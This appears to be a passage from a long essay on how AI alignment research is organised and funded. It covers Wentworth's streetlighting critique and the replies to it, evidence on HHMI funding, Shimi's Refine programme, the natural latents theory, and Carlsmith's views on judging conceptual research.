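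Carol finds her justification afterwards. She might add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it. She might say that an easier version is still useful, or that near-future AIs will be able to do the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, people like Carol don't question the work, because their friends treat it as useful. He adds that anyone argued out of one reason will promptly find another. This makes his diagnosis hard to test, since he can dismiss any defence of easier work as a rationalisation. At least two of Carol's reasons also describe ordinary scientific practice, and might be correct.

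### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth blames recruitment most of all. In his account, alignment has drawn its newcomers mainly from university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs' members are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He argues that few of them know enough to see a way into the core problems, while people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc often see one immediately. The qualification doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate degree. In the comments he explained that he meant physicists' large stock of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. They notice when a problem resembles one they know and try the same tools on it. He has tried training people to do this and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

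He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that they encourage each other to work on the core problems. He saw the beginnings of one at ILIAD, a theory conference for alignment researchers. A separate community might help, but although he wants to leave academia's reward system behind, his plan still depends on universities to train and supply many of the recruits. In 2021 he suggested looking for alignment researchers among postgraduates and adjunct professors.

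Possible recruits had mixed reactions. A doctoral student in physics wrote that applying to MATS was the only lead they had, and that it sounded like a good way to end up streetlighting. Another commenter doubted that the hard problems need a physicist's skills, and thought a willingness to stay confused for a long time was scarcer. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to a theory. A third commenter pointed out that funders would have to support people for years without being able to tell whether the work was any good.

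### The replies to Wentworth

Wentworth says his post assumes its main claim, that most researchers are streetlighting, because a proper defence would have to answer every researcher's reasons and would run to hundreds of pages. He links to earlier essays instead. One critical reviewer, writing about a year later, says those essays don't explain his view well enough, and sees most of the post as a fan of physics-style theory complaining that the average researcher has different tastes. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people at MATS, but gives no figures.

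The same reviewer thinks that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. If two problems matter equally and researchers can make progress on only one, they should work on that one. This is right when the problems do matter equally, but Wentworth claims that the easier problems contribute almost nothing to controlling an AI much more intelligent than people, and being easier can't make up for that. The two sides need to settle how much the easier work contributes before either can say much about priorities.

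Another commenter argues the opposite, that alignment researchers should have moved to experiments earlier, because the older theory often assumed unlimited computing power or a clean boundary between an AI and the world, and neither assumption fits a neural network. Theory is also more fun for newcomers to speculate about, while experiments involve a lot of drudgery. This usefully corrects the story of Alice and Bob, since people can drift into theory because it is enjoyable and never proves them wrong, especially where no reviewer or employer asks for results.

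Some critics defended the particular problems in Wentworth's story. One argued that the theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge apply to the worst case, and don't rule out a messy combination of methods that works in practice. Debate is also an odd choice for the easy problem, because a few years earlier Carey and Shimi had treated it as an example of work too unconventional for the main conferences. How hard a problem is to solve seems to be different from how hard the work is to publish, but the second premise tends to conflate them.

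Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that most work in any field is bad, often because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. His example is research on making AI more capable. He thinks at least 90% of the papers at a leading conference contribute nothing to general intelligence, yet progress has been alarmingly fast. Sceptics used to insist that neural networks only imitated the surface of language, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that turned out to be an important step.

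Wentworth replied that he worries less about the amount of bad work than about the most popular work being bad. Gao answered that this was true of capabilities research too, where the papers that mattered most got little attention at first. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could plausibly solve the core problems given about ten times as long as the field seems to have. Interpretability is largely experimental, and companies and universities both do it, so he can't be objecting to experiments or employers as such.

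Another comment offers an explanation that has little to do with incentives. MIRI pioneered the theoretical approach, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Shimi's history of the field suggests a related explanation. When MIRI dominated alignment, anyone who wanted to do applied work had to push hard against it, and some of the later resistance to conceptual research may be left over from that struggle.

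A second reviewer was more favourable and found the accounts of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment insightful. But they doubted that everyone should start from the big problem and work backwards, because researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. They also thought it may be a mistake to see alignment as a field for solving one problem rather than for understanding AI deeply.

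### A test from the life sciences

Biology offers better evidence on how funding affects research. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third and eventually won a Nobel Prize for the work. By his own account, his funding would have ended if he hadn't produced strong results in time.

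Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use an economic model to explain why funders discourage such risky projects. When a project fails, a funder can't tell whether the scientist took a worthwhile risk or didn't work hard enough. Rewarding only success encourages effort but discourages risk-taking, and protecting scientists from failure does the reverse. Funders of independent researchers have the same problem with Alice.

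*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more forgiving funding changes what scientists do. A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three years, and renewal is difficult after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds people instead of projects, usually for an initial five years. Its first review is lenient, eminent scientists give detailed feedback, and anyone who loses the appointment receives funding for another two years.

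The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes in similar fields, who still needed grants from elsewhere, mainly the NIH. Removing people with no good counterpart in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others. The researchers then weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment, and compared how each group's output changed.

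The study's preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and roughly doubled their number of papers in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which suggests they were taking more risks. They moved further from their earlier topics and wrote about newer ones. When they did apply to the NIH, its reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than the comparison group's.

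HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and its panels may have picked people who were about to try something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain the results, since similar panels had chosen the prizewinners. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than the others. The HHMI scientists were already exceptional, so the same terms might do less for an average researcher.

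The study supports Wentworth and Shimi's claim that incentives affect how adventurous research is. But every HHMI scientist kept a post at a university or research institute, so the terms of the funding produced the change without anyone leaving academia. The two groups' output also took four or five years to diverge. An independent researcher who must reapply within a year is under at least as much pressure as a biologist on a three-year NIH grant. To copy what worked for HHMI, an alignment funder would have to offer about five years of support, a lenient first review and detailed expert feedback. It could offer these to a university theorist as easily as to someone working alone.

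## What happened when independent research was tried

The third premise, that independent researchers on the forums can do conceptual work better, depends on what they have produced. In 2022, Shimi ran an experiment of sorts by trying to turn five people into independent researchers with their own agendas. Wentworth's research is a longer test, because he has pursued one agenda for years.

### Refine

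Shimi wanted far more people to approach alignment in different ways, and in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) he explained what he thought was stopping them. Nearly every way into conceptual research involved a mentor, and newcomers absorbed the mentor's assumptions along with the training. Many believed they had to know all the literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning, but Shimi considered none of these necessary. People who started alone got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, and newcomers rarely knew anyone they could ask.

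The complaint about feedback counts against the third premise, since public criticism is part of what the forums are supposed to offer in place of peer review. Shimi's relaxed view of mathematics also conflicts with Wentworth's later view that most newcomers fail because they lack technical knowledge.

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, with money from the LTFF. Shimi modelled it on start-up incubators. In choosing participants, he gave most weight to resourcefulness, then to unusual ideas, then to an understanding of alignment. The five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

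The participants spent two weeks reading and debating the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers can learn anything about their subject. For the next ten weeks they produced and criticised ideas, with Shimi helping them pick out each idea's assumptions, interesting parts and limits. If the discussion raised promising questions, the participant pursued them; otherwise they wrote the idea up and started on another. Shimi called himself a generalist mentor, meaning someone who can see the value and faults of almost any approach and doesn't steer people towards a favourite. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, agreed to look at some of the results.

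Refine aimed to produce new researchers with radically different agendas, and Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 by that standard in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. A third was still putting an agenda together, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

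Shimi was happier with Refine's other results. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told him the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although some participants had already worked in the field. Other researchers gave negative feedback.

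The posts don't seem to have solved the feedback problem. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists eight posts by participants. Five show no comments, and the most discussed shows three. These counts may leave out comments made only on LessWrong.

Shimi blamed the result on recruitment that was not targeted enough. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he would not find a linguist or a sociologist there. He thought he should also have selected harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could handle the strain of working independently, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

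He also faulted the teaching. The group had mostly discussed two of his own frameworks, including the six assumptions, and he now thought they should have started by criticizing existing models of alignment and surveying the state of the art. A mentor who wants to avoid passing on his assumptions probably shouldn't build the course around his own theories. His proposed change was also a partial concession to the people who had told newcomers to read the literature.

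Refine did not run a second cohort. Running one properly would have taken more work, and Shimi thought his research on methods at Conjecture was more neglected. He also thought MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual research, although four months earlier he had criticised it for training people to work on established agendas. He told a commenter that he had shared some of Refine's ideas with the MATS organisers, but he did not expect MATS to search for people from very different backgrounds.

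Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of creating researchers. He argued that a programme with that goal leaves the next generation to find out what needs doing. That might be sensible if the field had decades, or if he had no ideas himself, but he thought he had a plan and little time. This doubt is a bigger retreat than the score, because the case for independent research is a call for people as well as money, and Shimi no longer thought that finding such people was the best use of his time.

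### What five people can show

A score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence that the idea was bad. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be excellent for three months' work, the programme would still score zero about a third of the time. Even if each had a 45% chance, it would score zero about one time in twenty. The score counts only against the very hopeful view that most carefully chosen people will produce something radically new after three months of money, freedom and criticism. Shimi also judged the participants within weeks of the programme's end, while Wentworth took about a year after leaving his job to get his first grant.

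The good outcomes are just as hard to interpret. Nobody knows what the five would have done without Refine, and their own guesses in an exit survey can't replace a comparison group. When a commenter asked whether similar programmes had figures on the conceptual researchers they produced, Shimi knew of none. The participants also had a mentor, a company's support and one another, so Refine tested a way of producing independent researchers more than it tested working independently.

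### Wentworth's research

Wentworth has had much longer. His agenda starts from the idea that a useful concept is a summary. Someone who wants to know how one part of the world affects distant parts needs only the few details that matter far away. *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that most human concepts work like this, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

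If Wentworth is right, people could look inside an advanced AI and recognise some of its concepts. He would then look for one that would make a good goal and redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it, which he calls retargeting the search.

To make the idea precise, he uses latents, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly but that explain what people do observe. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* has a simple example. Alice and Bob see the same list of numbers and make the same predictions about it. Alice thinks the numbers are rolls of a loaded die, so her latent is the die's bias. Bob uses a complicated neural network. The question is whether anything in Bob's model corresponds to the bias.

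Let X₁ be the first 500 of 1,000 rolls, X₂ the second 500, and Λ the bias. The bias is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: for someone who knows the bias, the first half of the rolls is no further help in predicting the second. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either half is enough to work out the bias, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. With a real die this holds only approximately.

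Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that when Alice's latent meets both conditions, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate Alice's from it. Bob's latent must also account for everything that links the two halves. Each half reveals the bias, so the bias is part of that link, and Bob's latent must contain that information in some form.

They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose the first 500 rolls themselves as his latent, or the second 500. So Alice can be sure of calculating her latent from Bob's only if she could calculate it from either half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

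Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the result, which matters because the interesting cases are usually approximate. In one of their examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem puts a similarly small limit on the uncertainty of someone who knows only the coin's bias.

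This is a real result, but it depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about the rolls and agree on how to divide them up. A human and a superintelligence might agree about dice but disagree about much else. The theorem guarantees only that the information is somewhere in Bob's latent, and people might still be unable to find it in a neural network. It also doesn't show that honesty or harm is a natural latent like a die's bias.

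### From theorem to practice

The 2025 paper replaced one from about a year earlier that Wentworth and Lorell call mediocre. The earlier paper used a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent, which gave weaker guarantees. They thought they had proved that the stricter kind exists wherever the looser kind does, but they admit in the forum version of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw. They list the problem as open.

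Practical tests have gone worse. In late 2023 and early 2024 the two spent three or four months trying to build an image editor on top of an existing image-generating network. They hoped natural latents inside the network would match human concepts, letting a user, for example, move one person's head. It didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to consider the project a major mistake. Several weeks on the physics of fluids also produced nothing notable. An earlier experiment on a small network had gone about as well as the image editor, though it aimed only to move anything at all in a natural way.

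Wentworth has since returned to theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he describes two lines of work. The first is to study physical systems and ask why certain summaries suit them. Natural latents help show what information a summary must carry, but not how best to represent it or what laws connect the quantities in it. The second is to train different neural networks on data from the physical world, such as video, and look for regularities in how they represent it. He thinks the second is much less developed.

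Outsiders disagree about the value of this work. One reviewer wrote that an earlier *Natural Latents* post deserves to be remembered as a LessWrong classic because it is a step towards translating between very different models of the world. Another researcher, who had studied Wentworth's technical ideas for some time, admired his ambition to solve the whole problem but found the ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection. A commenter on the 2025 plan guessed that about 10,000 people in history had added at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, but thought he was very probably among the ten people who have publicly shown the best understanding of alignment.

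Wentworth and Lorell note that different neural networks often develop similar internal representations, which suggests that concepts converge. A critic replies that these networks all learn from photographs, text and code made by people, so they may have converged on a human view of the world rather than on the world itself. Another commenter argues that love and humour depend on having a human kind of mind and may not be natural concepts for an AI. If so, the theory could be right about dice and gases but still not supply a goal worth giving to an AI.

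### Working alone

Wentworth's record shows that an independent researcher can pursue an original agenda for at least six years and prove results with it, but not that he would have done worse in a university or a company. He also hasn't really worked alone. He estimates that working with David Lorell has roughly tripled his productivity, and at the end of 2024 he thought he needed another improvement of about that size to be on track.

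Publishing on the forums has not made the work easy to pick up, either. Someone who had run communications at MIRI began studying alignment full time in January 2026, with Wentworth as a guide. They report that a few hours of his explanations give them about a week's material, and that he has never properly written down much of what he knows. They plan to write it down for him. Learning from him directly is close to the apprenticeship that Shimi blamed for passing on assumptions, but it may be the only way to learn a theory that he has only partly written down.

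Another independent researcher, who quit a job and spent six months training, suspects people are generally more productive in organisations or groups. They were writing about experimental work, where feedback is easier to get. They also expect that people who struggle without feedback will drift towards experiments, especially small studies of the insides of neural networks, where tools and examples already exist. Independence could therefore push people away from the conceptual research Wentworth and Shimi want more of.

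In 2022 Shimi thought the field was progressing through productive mistakes, but he has since become much gloomier. In a later essay, *A Methodologist's Apology*, he writes that alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years". He says this in passing, without arguing for it, and it covers companies and universities as much as the forums, so it doesn't favour either way of working. But it is a negative judgement on the decade in which independent conceptual research was tried.

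In the same essay, Shimi asks why physicists almost always fail at complex problems outside physics, including alignment. His answer is that a method succeeds by exploiting some regularity in its subject. Many physical processes follow well-behaved mathematical functions, so physicists can take shortcuts that may not exist in medicine or the social sciences. If this is true, Wentworth's plan to recruit people with a physicist's knowledge of mathematics looks much less promising. But Shimi gives no figures on how often physicists fail, and natural abstraction is itself the hypothesis that the world has regularities of this kind, which any capable mind would use.

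### Can anyone judge conceptual work?

In a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check some research by whether a number goes up, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. In ordinary science, they can run experiments or check proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue, without a final result to settle the question. His examples outside alignment are philosophy, forecasting the far future and some political debate, where people have disagreed for a very long time.

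Carlsmith's use of "conceptual" is narrower than Shimi's, which includes mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can be checked formally, and their abandoned proof shows that such checks catch errors. Whether natural latents are the right way to think about an AI's concepts is a conceptual question in Carlsmith's sense, at least until someone builds a working tool. Such questions can become testable later, as with early ideas about AI deception, Carlsmith's example, which researchers can now test on real models.

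He also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. Funders of independent research make a similar judgment when they rely on references.

One forum commenter argued that people can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing a key idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same trouble getting good suggestions from AI, and that he was looking for reasons alignment would be harder. Another commenter thought the sciences cope because people with good judgement can keep gathering evidence, as they did for continental drift, until everyone else concedes. This commenter thought no such evidence ever refutes bad philosophical ideas, so the people who hold them can advance and hire others who agree.

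Carlsmith expects careful thought to help somewhat in judging conceptual research, but he considers people's record of evaluating it fairly weak and notes that they disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He hopes experiments can help indirectly, by testing methods of judging research, such as debate between AI systems or breaking a hard question into smaller ones. It is unclear how much these methods can help, and they are harder to test on conceptual work because there is seldom an agreed answer to compare the results with.
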